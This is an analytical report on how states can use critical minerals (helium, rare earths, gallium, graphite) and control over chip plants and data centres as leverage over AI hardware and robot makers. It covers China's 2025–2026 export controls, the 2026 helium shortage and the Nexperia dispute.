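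States have held up investors most often in copper, but they have little power over copper buyers. Chile, the largest producer, mines 23% of the world's copper, followed by Congo with 14% and Peru with 12%. Recycled copper meets about a third of world demand. Aluminium conducts about 60% as well as copper and can replace it in overhead lines. A common rule of thumb was that buyers would switch to aluminium once copper cost three times as much, but the switch hasn't happened, even though copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years. A state could therefore make buyers pay more for copper, but it could not cut off their supply unless several other large producers joined it.

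### The helium shortage of 2026

Chip plants use helium to carry heat away from chips during manufacture. Qatar separates helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, its main complex for liquefied natural gas (LNG). Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* reports that Iranian drone strikes forced the complex offline on 2 March 2026, which removed about 30% of the world's helium supply. Two days later the state company, QatarEnergy, declared force majeure. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz also stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry helium, according to Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry*.

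Chipmakers did look badly exposed. No other gas can replace helium at a reasonable cost. Moses Chan, a physicist at Penn State, told Marketplace that neon might be 10,000 times more expensive (*Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Taiwan had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao's *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* reported that South Korea got 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar, and that another consultant thought chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. Helium also leaks from its containers at about 1% a day, according to the research firm IDTechEx. At that rate, a full container would lose half its gas in ten weeks even if no one used any.

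If South Korean plants depended on Qatar as much as the country did, a six-week stock would have lasted them about nine weeks. Yet *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reported no measurable effect on the chip industry's production or sales after ten weeks. *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* (Petroni and Orru) reported that plants around the world were still running at their usual pace in late June. Some companies may have held more than six weeks' supply, but they also found helium elsewhere.

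Chipmakers could do so mainly because they could pay more than anyone else. They use about a quarter of the world's helium. Suppose the world normally produces 100 units, of which chipmakers use 25. If supply falls to 70 and chipmakers outbid the others for their full 25, everyone else gets 45 instead of 75, a cut of 40%. The real cut was probably smaller, because the helium market had been in surplus the year before, according to Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom*.

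Spot prices rose by 40–100% within weeks, according to the market research firm TrendForce. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, expected the disruption to cut its profit margin by about half a percentage point each quarter. This roughly fits the cost-share argument that even a large rise in the price of the gas adds little to the cost of a chip.

Recycling and storage helped too. According to Hutcheson, TSMC, the large Taiwanese chipmaker, recovers 80–90% of its helium on site, so such a plant needs to buy at most a fifth of what it uses. Gas companies also store helium in underground salt caverns. An analyst at Moody's told Petroni and Orru that these hold more than the chip industry uses in a year. By July, the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and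 Japan*).

Other governments made the shortage worse while protecting their own users. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*), and China followed with a temporary export ban on 10 July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the disruption to end quickly. Neither government seems to have been attempting holdup, since neither asked buyers for anything. But when one supplier fails, a buyer can also lose a second one whose government restricts exports in response to the shortage.

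The disruption has far outlasted the stocks people worried about in March. About 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity was still offline in September, according to *Qatar LNG won't return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say* (Gnana, 2026). Marketplace reported in November that about 30% of the world's helium supply remained cut off. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, had not heard of any chip plant closing, but Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American manufacturer, said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries.

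Plants can stay open and still make fewer of some chips. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* argues that the main danger is that scarce capacity will gradually shift towards the most profitable products. AI chips are among the most profitable, so makers of cars and cheap electronics would probably run short of chips before AI companies did.

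The helium shortage suggests that a buyer's dependence on one seller matters less than that seller's share of the world market. Taiwan got almost all its rare gases from Qatar but could still replace them, because other countries had helium to sell and other users could not afford to pay as much. If China halted gallium exports, by contrast, users elsewhere would have to share about 1% of normal world production, plus any stocks they held, and could not buy more that year at any price.

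Helium production is also less concentrated than gallium production or the refining of rare earths and cobalt. By Hutcheson's figures, the United States and Canada produced 46% of the world's helium in 2025, and Qatar produced 33%. If the United States and Canada are counted as one supplier, those shares alone give an HHI of about 3,200. The United States is now probably the state with the most power over helium buyers in Asia, but it has little to gain from using it, because American companies design many of the chips those buyers make.

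### What a humanoid robot contains

Robots depend more on a single group of metals than data centres do. Electronic Design's *The Attraction in Biomimetic Robots?* estimates that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, has about 40 actuators to move its joints. The actuators' motors contain copper windings and permanent magnets. The article puts the magnets at about 8 pounds (3.6 kg) per robot, the same as in a Tesla Model S. Argus Media gives 3.5–4 kg for a typical humanoid, and the market research firm Adamas Intelligence gives about 4 kg for an advanced one. These estimates, which may not be independent, work out at roughly 100 grams of magnet per actuator.

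The magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but have about a tenth of the magnetic strength. A motor with weaker magnets must be larger to produce the same force, which is a problem inside a robot's arm. Fortune reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said the company's Optimus robot needs the neodymium magnets for arm motors that won't overheat or break in a small space.

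Neodymium magnets lose strength as they get hot, so manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium. Both are heavy rare earths, and countries outside China's sphere of influence produce negligible amounts of them, according to Policy Gradients' *The robot boom has a magnet problem*. These two are probably the hardest elements in a robot to replace. A robot maker that buys its magnets from Japan or Germany may still depend on China for the dysprosium in them.

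Manufacturers can reduce their use of rare earths. Akimitsu reports that they use nearly 30% less per unit than in 2010. The US Department of Energy estimates that if heavy rare earths doubled in price, makers of certain magnets would cut the heavy rare earth content by about 43%. Using less would stretch a limited supply but couldn't make up for a complete loss. Recycling would add little for now, because less than 5% of old magnets are collected.

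Gears are mostly steel, so no state controls them through a mineral. But compact gears for robot joints have to be very precise, and relatively few companies make them well. A government could require export licences for these gears, much as Japan did for its chip-making chemicals. It could also restrict finished motors, since even robots assembled in the United States rely largely on foreign ones. But a factory that winds motors should be quicker to build than a rare-earth refinery.

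Cobalt matters less for batteries than it used to. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt, had more than 55% of the electric-car market in 2025, up from about 10% in 2020. They store less energy for their weight, which is a bigger drawback in a walking robot than in a data centre's backup supply. Graphite is harder to avoid because almost all lithium-ion batteries use it, whichever metals are in the other electrode. Manufacturers can make it synthetically, but China's share of battery-grade synthetic graphite is 91–94%, so switching from natural graphite would not reduce dependence on China.

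### Magnet demand at stated production volumes

Forecasts of robot production differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Policy Gradients contrasts a low estimate from Goldman Sachs of 700,000 humanoids a year by 2035 with Musk's prediction of 10 billion in total by 2040, which would mean making nearly a billion a year through the 2030s. Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* calculates that 10 billion robots would use 186 times the current annual output of neodymium magnets. At 4 kg of magnets per robot, that implies a current world output of about 215,000 tonnes a year.

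| Robots per year | Basis | Magnets (tonnes) | Compared with current world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Within Adamas Intelligence's range for 2026–27 | 80 | 0.04% |
| 700,000 | Goldman Sachs's low case for 2035 | 2,800 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | Tesla's projection, undated | 4,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 billion | Musk's prediction, yearly average | 4 million | 19 times |

At production of up to about a million robots a year, robot makers would need few enough magnets that they could outbid other users, as chipmakers did with helium. At an assumed $100 a kilogram, the magnets in a $20,000 robot cost $400, or 2% of its price. If magnet prices tripled, the robot would cost 4% more.

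Officials can refuse a small shipment as easily as a large one, so needing only small quantities doesn't protect a robot maker from export licences. Adamas Intelligence's *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (2025) estimated that 2,000 Optimus robots would need less than 10 tonnes of magnets, containing only kilograms of dysprosium or terbium. China's licensing rules still affected Tesla's supply that year. The article predicted that Tesla could find a handful of suitable magnet makers outside China within a year, which is plausible for 10 tonnes of magnets but much less so for 4,000.

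Making a billion robots a year would require world magnet capacity to grow many times over. Where companies built the new capacity would then matter much more than who the suppliers are today, and China's share could fall a long way or stay the same. The mines and refineries would take years to build, so investment would have to start long before the robots existed.

### Ratings

The ratings below are a judgement of how badly a one-year halt in exports from the main source would hurt makers of AI hardware or robots elsewhere. They leave out cost share, which is small for nearly all of these inputs. Companies say little about their stocks of these inputs, so except for helium the ratings assume that stocks would run out within the year.

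| Input | Main source | Substitutes | Other supply | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium and terbium | China, nearly all | Magnets can use less | Very little; years to build | Very high |
| Neodymium magnets | China, about 92% | Much weaker magnets | Some makers elsewhere, but too few for mass production | High |
| Gallium | China, 99% | Silicon in some converters | Recovery units at alumina plants | High, but could fall within years |
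| Tungsten | China, 79% | Partial | Mines in several countries; slow to expand | High |
| Graphite | China, 93% of processing | Synthetic, also mostly Chinese | Widespread ore, few processors | High for batteries |
| High-purity quartz | United States, most | Limited | Limited | High for Chinese wafer makers, low for American ones |
| Silicon metal | China, 87% | None | Smelters wherever power is cheap | Medium |
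| Tantalum | Congo and Rwanda, over half | Ceramic capacitors for some uses | Several smaller producers | Medium |
| Cobalt | China, 79% of refining | Cobalt-free batteries | Recycling, other refiners | Low to medium |
| Helium | United States and Canada, 46% | None at reasonable cost | Caverns, recycling, outbidding other users | Low to medium |
| Tin | Several countries | Limited | Several large producers | Low |
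| Copper | Chile, 23% of mining | Aluminium for some uses | Many producers, recycling | Low |

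## What happened when China restricted its refined metals?

China is the main source of five of the six inputs with the highest exposure ratings, and between 2023 and 2025 it put export controls on all five. It has since paused some of these controls, but not the ones that did the most damage.

### The dispute with Japan and the first controls on chip metals

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. Japanese importers soon reported that rare earths from China had stopped arriving. Chou, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, describes this as a cut-off, but Chinese officials denied at the time that they had ordered one. Prices outside China soared until mid-2011 and then collapsed. The American company Molycorp spent heavily to reopen the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California and went bankrupt in 2015.

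China next restricted metals used in chips, and began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. It restricted some graphite products that December. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite. Many observers saw this as retaliation for the Biden administration's tighter limits on chip technology for China, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The IEA reports that China added tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum to its controls in February 2025.

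Combs (2025) told a US congressional commission that many of these announcements had surprised the companies affected, and that companies looking for other suppliers often had few good options outside China. Some American buyers went through third countries instead, and US imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico jumped after the 2024 ban. A ban on exports to one country is hard to enforce because traders elsewhere can buy the metal and resell it, but buying this way costs more and works only while China keeps supplying the country in between.

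### The magnet licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and the compounds, metals and magnets that contain them. Neodymium was not on the list, but the rule covered neodymium magnets with added dysprosium or terbium, including many that carmakers and robot makers need.

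IEA's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025) reports that exports fell steeply that April and May. Carmakers in Europe, the United States and other regions had trouble getting magnets, and some cut production or temporarily closed factories. In early June, according to Chou, car industry officials warned that their stocks of certain components would run out within days.

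China required licences for these exports but had not banned them. Delays in issuing the licences were enough to stop factories on other continents. The carmakers had much less stock than the chipmakers who faced the helium shortage a year later, and almost nobody outside China made the magnets. The chipmakers had weeks of stock and could buy helium from other countries.

The licences delayed robot makers too. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that China wanted assurances that the magnets for Tesla's Optimus robots would not have a military use. The delay is hard to measure because companies were making so few humanoid robots at the time.

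Many magnet makers tried to get around the rule by replacing the restricted elements with holmium, a rare earth that was not on the list. China added it in October.

### The rules of October 2025

The rules that China announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. They extended the controls to five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and much of the equipment for processing rare earths. They also applied to goods made outside China. From 1 December, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to sell a product, even within its own country, if certain Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of the product's value. A $10,000 component containing just over $10 of controlled material would have needed a licence.

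Under the rules, officials were to decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses. The IEA also lists AI data centres among the sectors at risk, because they use components that contain the controlled elements.

In its 2026 outlook, the IEA estimates that full use of the October rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. Actual losses would probably be lower, because some companies would get licences, others would have stocks, and factories could make up part of the lost output later. But the rules would have given Chinese officials some say over a very large part of the world's manufacturing.

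### What each side gave up in the truce

The part of the rules that covered foreign-made goods never took effect. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025, and the next month China suspended the October rules for a year. It also suspended its 2024 ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept the April 2025 licence requirements.

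The United States lowered its tariffs. It also suspended for one year a September 2025 rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Soon afterwards, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which are more capable than the H20 chips he had blocked it from selling there earlier in 2025. Nvidia had lobbied for permission to sell to China, so it isn't clear how much China's mineral restrictions influenced this concession.

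Many of the measures the two governments gave up were only a few weeks old. A government that expects to negotiate has a reason to announce severe restrictions first, since it can then withdraw them in exchange for concessions. Affected companies still cannot safely ignore the announcement, because they don't know which restrictions will be negotiated away.

The truce is a self-enforcing agreement, since no court could make either side keep it, and both sides have tested it. In June 2026, after the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military, China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies. On 16 November the United States tightened its export controls. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the new rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that Chinese companies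 use. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers then halted some shipments to China, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November, eight days after the American announcement, it extended the suspension of the gallium ban by two months, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). It had similarly extended its suspension of the October rules on 9 November. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including 20% on China.

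| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths, equipment and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

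The truce also expires on 10 January, and the two presidents expect to meet before then at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December.

After a year of truce, rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The IEA wrote in October 2025 that trade volumes had recovered from their fall that spring, so either shipments dropped again or the two accounts cover different things, such as all magnets in one and only the controlled elements in the other. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that China has learned not to fulfil a promise all at once: "They'll do it step by step." By delivering slowly, China keeps shipments it can offer at the next meeting or withhold if the United States breaks its side of the deal.

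### Prices and new supply

According to the IEA's 2026 outlook, gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. If traders could export freely, they would buy in China and sell in Europe until the prices differed by little more than the cost of shipping. The gap therefore roughly measures how tightly the licences still restrict supply. The gap was this wide in 2026 even though China had suspended its harshest rules.

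As a result, a Chinese robot maker has a small cost advantage over a European one. The magnets in a $20,000 robot cost about $400 at the price assumed earlier, and rare earths make up around 40% of that, or $160. If all of those rare earths cost five times as much, the robot would cost $640 more, or about 3%. The more serious risk for the European company is that it will not get a licence.

The price gap should also encourage new refineries. The IEA estimates that operating costs are about 50% higher on average outside the dominant country, and that the capital cost of a refining project is 20% to over 150% higher. Both differences are much smaller than a fivefold difference in price. Suppose the Chinese price of a metal is $100, the European price is $500, and a new European refinery needs $200 to cover all its costs. If China lifted its controls, the European price would fall to about $100.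 The refinery would still break even over its working life if the controls lasted for a quarter of that time.

Yet the Baker Institute (2026) finds that the mineral supply chain the United States and its allies are trying to build cannot yet attract private capital without support while it competes with prices set in China. One likely reason is that lenders want to be paid every year, including years when the price is $100. Another is that one new refinery could lower the European price by itself because these markets are so small. The refinery's owner would also have sunk money into a plant whose value depends on China's export policy. Several governments now offer price guarantees to solve this problem.

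Magnet plants opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025, and new American projects and higher production in Malaysia made rare-earth refining slightly less concentrated. Magnet making is progressing more slowly than refining. The IEA projects that by 2035, existing and planned refineries in diversified regions could process about two-thirds of the rare earths mined there, but planned magnet factories could use only a third. For one important method of improving magnets, only one company outside China supplies the equipment, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

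### Why this is holdup of buyers

The refineries in these disputes are Chinese, and China has not taken anything from a foreign owner. The sunk costs are abroad, in car plants and motor designs that need a particular magnet. Orano could at least take Niger to a tribunal over its mine, but a carmaker that closes for a week because a licence is late has no investment in China's refineries to claim for.

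The cost to China is mostly lost trade. Let C be the value of the concession a state wants and p its chance of getting it. Let S be the sales it gives up by restricting exports, and F the value of the future customers it loses. Restricting exports pays when

p × C > S + F.

For rare-earth magnets, S is small. China exported 58,000 tonnes of them in 2024, worth $5.8 billion at an assumed price of $100 a kilogram, so a complete halt for three months would cost about $1.5 billion in sales. The IEA considers $6.5 trillion of foreign production at risk, more than a thousand times the value of China's annual magnet exports. F is much harder to estimate, and most of the disagreement about China's leverage is about how large F is.

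F plays much the same role as L, the lost investment and sanctions that follow when a state seizes a mine. But a state can seize a given mine only once, and then has to run it. China can restrict exports, suspend the restriction, and threaten to restore it two months later, while its refineries keep supplying its own manufacturers.

### What a licence tells the government

Akimitsu describes an idea from the political scientists Farrell and Newman, that whoever controls a central point in a network can deny others access and gather information from whatever passes through. An export licence provides both powers.

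Applicants for a dual-use licence state who will use the material and what for. A ministry that reads enough applications can work out which foreign companies need which metals, and perhaps which would run out first. ORF America's *China’s Critical Mineral Export Controls* describes China's controls as partly an attempt to map importers in this way. Chou argues that the shortages and licence backlogs are also part of a strategy to obtain foreign technology. A company desperate for magnets might well hand over designs, or move production to China, to get them. But any licensing system, including the American one for chips, collects information about end users, so the fact that China collects it is weak evidence of a wider plan.

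Officials can also use licences to target particular companies. In February 2026 China put 20 Japanese entities, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list because it could not verify the end users of its exports, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026). The ten American companies on the June 2026 list included MP Materials, which now runs the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that the order also forbids anyone in any country to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to the ten companies, which is meant to stop the kind of detour that antimony took.

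These two companies are trying to replace Chinese supply. MP Materials has its own ore, so the order probably affects it most through other things it buys from China, such as processing equipment. China said the list was a response to the Pentagon's move and a matter of national security. A government that can delay its customers' alternative suppliers can keep F small, whatever its motive.

Targeting also provokes less political opposition. A general ban would unite all buyers against China, whereas licences let it supply a German carmaker while refusing an American defence company. The German carmaker then has less reason to pay for a new refinery.

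### Does the leverage wear out with use?

Foundation for American Innovation's *Critical Mineral Security* (2026) argues that after fifteen years of attention and tens of billions of dollars in funding, the United States still relies overwhelmingly on China for critical minerals, in some cases more than before. Figures for magnets support this, since China made about half of the world's sintered permanent magnets two decades ago and makes 94% now. The 2010 dispute did not stop its share from growing.

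The aftermath of that dispute may explain why. Once prices collapsed, buyers had little reason to pay more for metal from elsewhere, and Molycorp failed. A state that restricts exports briefly and then sells cheaply may suffer little lasting harm, because buyers become less afraid of losing supply while the companies that built new mines in response still have debts to pay.

David Kemp makes the sceptical case in *Assessing the Real China Critical-Minerals Threat*, published in October 2026 by C3 Solutions, an American policy group. He accepts that China's dominance is real and that it has used minerals as leverage, but he thinks this dominance grew out of comparative advantage, industrial policies with domestic aims, and a Western retreat from a dirty industry. He sees little sign of a long-term plan to coerce anyone. If China built the industry for its economic benefits, using it as a weapon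 gives up some of those benefits, which probably limits how far China will go. Kemp adds that China's controls have overwhelmingly been responses to restrictions by the United States and its allies.

Kemp's argument about cost becomes stronger as the controls move from metals to manufactured goods. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* notes that China also dominates intermediate products such as silicon wafers and permanent magnets, so it has more to withhold. But these goods have commercial value to Chinese companies, and Trivium China's *The China chokepoints nobody's watching* suggests that this makes China's behaviour harder to predict. China loses very little by withholding a few tonnes of dysprosium, but withholding motors would hurt a much larger Chinese industry with many more workers.

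Other sceptics expect the leverage to erode, because high prices attract new producers and lead buyers to use less. Morrison, a former Australian prime minister, makes a political version of this argument in *China Overplayed Its Hand on Critical Minerals*. He writes that the United States and Australia agreed in October 2025 to mobilize at least $1 billion for mineral projects, and that by April 2026 this had grown to $3.5 billion across 11 projects. But the IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths alone would take around $60 billion over ten years. Governments have also been much quicker to announce money for minerals than to spend it.

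A few measurements could help settle whether the leverage is eroding.

| Measurement | Sign of erosion | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top country's share of refining | Falls | Slightly down for rare earths; up from 70% to 72% on average for other minerals (2023–2025) |
| Price in Europe compared with China | Falls while exports stay restricted | About 5 times for gallium, dysprosium and terbium |
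| Magnet factories in diversified regions | Keep pace with mines | Planned capacity is a third of expected mine output in 2035 |
| Damage from a new cutoff | Less than in April 2025 | No new cutoff on that scale yet |

The price gap is probably the most useful of these, but only together with export volumes. If the gap narrows because China approves more licences, China still has its leverage. If it narrows while Chinese exports stay low, buyers must have found other sources or learned to manage without the metal.

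So far the evidence favours the view that China's leverage will last at least several more years. Chinese gallium should be among the easier metals to replace, since existing alumina plants elsewhere could recover it, yet three years after China began licensing exports, Europeans were still paying about five times the Chinese price. Replacing Chinese dysprosium and terbium will probably take longer. China can also restrict a substitute quickly once it sees buyers adopting it, as it did with holmium, although the suspension has kept holmium available for now.

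Kemp could still be right about how often China will use this power, which is a different question from how long the power will last. China's response to the American chip rule in November 2026 fits his view, because China extended the suspension despite an obvious provocation. The response would also make sense if China wanted to keep its threat for the Miami summit three weeks later. China's restraint also had a drawback, as its mineral leverage did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls during a truce.

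## Can states take chip plants and data centres as they take mines?

Foreign companies own many of the chip plants and data centres that use China's refined metals, and the host states could try to take value from the owners, as Papua New Guinea did at Panguna. How much a state would get depends on what the plant or data centre is worth without its owner.

### How chip plants and data centres differ from mines

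| | Copper mine | Advanced chip plant | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Decades | Building: decades. Machines: ten years or more, but no longer the most advanced after a few | Building: decades. AI chips: about five years |
| Could the state run it alone? | Often, once local workers know how | Very unlikely | Probably, for a few years |
| Continuing foreign supplies | Machinery and spare parts | Machine servicing, chemicals, chip designs | New chips, software |
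| Can the output be sold elsewhere? | Yes, on a world market | Mostly only to the customers whose designs it makes | Yes, over a network, or the state can use it |

A government that seized an advanced chip plant would struggle to keep it running. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the machines need ASML's engineers and spare parts. Akimitsu gives this market the maximum concentration score of 10,000. Advanced packaging, which joins an AI processor to its memory, scores 8,100 because one firm does close to 90% of it. The plant would also need customers. TSMC makes chips to designs owned by companies such as Nvidia, and Nvidia would be very unlikely to send its next design to a newly seized plant. Memory is a more standard product, so a state could sell it more easily, but it would still need ASML's machines to make it.

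A data centre is easier to run than a chip plant, but it needs new chips every few years. Cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. It also needs software. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI with twentieth-century oil concessions, reports that Nvidia's licences for its business software start at $4,500 per chip per year. At that price, licences for 10,000 chips would cost $45 million a year. A state that had seized the data centre could refuse to pay, but it would then lose Nvidia's support.

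A data centre's owner can also ship the chips to another country, an option that a mining company lacks. Suppose a data centre earns $500 million a year and spends $100 million on electricity and $50 million on other running costs. If the chips were worthless elsewhere, the host state could raise the electricity bill to almost $450 million before the owner would switch them off. If the chips could earn $300 million a year elsewhere, after all running costs and the cost of moving them, the owner would leave once the bill passed $150 million. The host state can weaken this option by banning the export of the equipment, but it would have to do so before the owner moved the chips.

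### When would a host seize a data centre?

A state seizes a project when (e − t) × V > L, meaning the extra share of the surplus it would keep is worth more than the investment it would lose and the sanctions it would face. In this example, V = 2,000 and L = 900, in millions of dollars, as before, but the host has promised low taxes and gets only a tenth of the surplus (t = 0.1).

A host that depends on foreign chips and software might keep 30% of the surplus after a seizure. It would gain (0.3 − 0.1) × 2,000 = 400, which is less than 900, so it would not seize the data centre. A host with its own customers and another chip supplier might keep 70%. It would gain 1,200, which is more than 900, so it would seize the data centre. Seizure is worthwhile only if the host would keep more than 55% of the surplus (e > 0.55).

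The state hosting the mine could also keep 70%, but it did not take the mine at V = 2,000 because it already received 40% of the surplus. Tax breaks therefore have a drawback for the company, because they give the state more to gain from breaking its promise.

This temptation passes quickly, because the chips lose value as they age. If V falls linearly to zero over five years, it drops below 1,500 after 15 months, and even the host that could keep 70% no longer gains from seizure. The temptation returns only when the owner installs new chips. The owner can see how the host behaves before sending them, so a data centre is much more like the manufacturing plants in Thomas and Worrall's model than a copper mine is. L may also be larger than 900 if the host badly wants the next generation of chips, and smaller if it can buy them elsewhere.

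The calculation includes only money. A government might want the computing power for its army or its own AI models, and then losing foreign customers would matter less. It might also seize a data centre for its data, which could be worth more than the machines.

### Do tax breaks fit the theory?

Jaakkola and colleagues predict low taxes on projects that produce their output quickly. If a government can commit to a tax rate for five years and an AI chip lasts about five years, that commitment covers most of the chip's earnings. Data centres should then pay less tax than mines, and they usually do. More than thirty American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

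But the theory explains why data centres are taxed less than mines better than it explains the size of the gap. Even the quickly depleted mine in the model pays about 54% in tax, and no data-centre host charges close to that. The model assumes that one country has deposits found nowhere else, whereas a company can put a data centre wherever it finds power, land and a fast network, so competition between hosts would keep taxes low even if chips lasted fifty years.

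Chip plants help to separate the two explanations. According to Deccan Herald, they take years to build and cost tens of billions of dollars, so the model would class them as slow projects and predict high taxes. Governments have instead paid companies to build them, which suggests that competition matters more than how fast a project pays back. The length of the tax breaks also suggests this. Virginia's exemption can last until 2050 for the largest investors, long enough for several generations of chips. Companies would have little reason to want such a long promise if they cared only about the machines they were installing now.

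Loudoun County, in the same state, taxes the computers in its data centres every year and gets a large part of its revenue from them. Companies keep building there because so many networks already meet in the county. The county can charge for that location, a little as the owner of a rich ore body can charge for the ore. Most governments that want data centres have no comparable location to offer.

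### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

The Dutch intervention in Nexperia is the clearest recent case of a state taking control of a foreign-owned chipmaker. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025).

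The government accused Nexperia's Chinese chief executive of improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. Separately, some of the company's board members went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the shares with a trustee. The ministry denied any part in the court's decision in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025). It also said it had been seeking an exemption for Nexperia from the American rule on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, so pressure from Washington may have contributed to the intervention.

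China responded by restricting exports from all of Nexperia's sites in the country. This was a serious threat because about 70% of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The plant cuts up wafers made in Hamburg and Manchester, then packages and tests the chips. China agreed to let supplies resume as part of its truce with the United States, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* notes that Nexperia still had to tell the minister about transfers.

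China's retaliation was much quicker than most sanctions against mining countries. After a mine seizure, the owner's home government usually has to cut aid or trade that has nothing to do with the mine, but Nexperia's largest finishing plant was already in China. In the seizure condition, the Netherlands had a low e, because it controlled only half of the production process, and a high L, because the other half was in the owner's home state.

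Suspending the order didn't return the company to Wingtech, because the court's measures stayed in force. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and kept the chief executive suspended, as ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (2026) reported. By then the company had split. The Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to China, and the Chinese units no longer followed its instructions. Just Auto quotes the court as saying that the split had severely disrupted production and put customer deliveries at risk.

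Each half then began building what it lacked. The Chinese unit worked with local manufacturers on larger wafers. Its top executive said in August that it had gone from the cutoff to mass production in under 11 months, according to the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang (2026), in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*). A month later Yicai described the same output as risk production, the early runs before a process is fully proven. The state newspaper therefore probably made the recovery sound more complete than it was. The Dutch side has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

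Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026, to 1.5 billion yuan, and the company has threatened a claim under an investment treaty, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). Some of that fall may be due to accounting, since a parent company normally stops counting the sales of a subsidiary it no longer controls. The Dutch state has not obviously gained any money, so its restrictions on Nexperia are hard to call an expropriation under Duncan's definition, though the difference may not matter much to Wingtech.

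The Chinese and Dutch governments both backed talks between Nexperia and its parent, Wingtech, in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*), but the dispute was still getting worse late that year. A court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company (Global Times, 2026, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*). Nexperia sued Wingtech for $2 billion, accusing it of building a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim.

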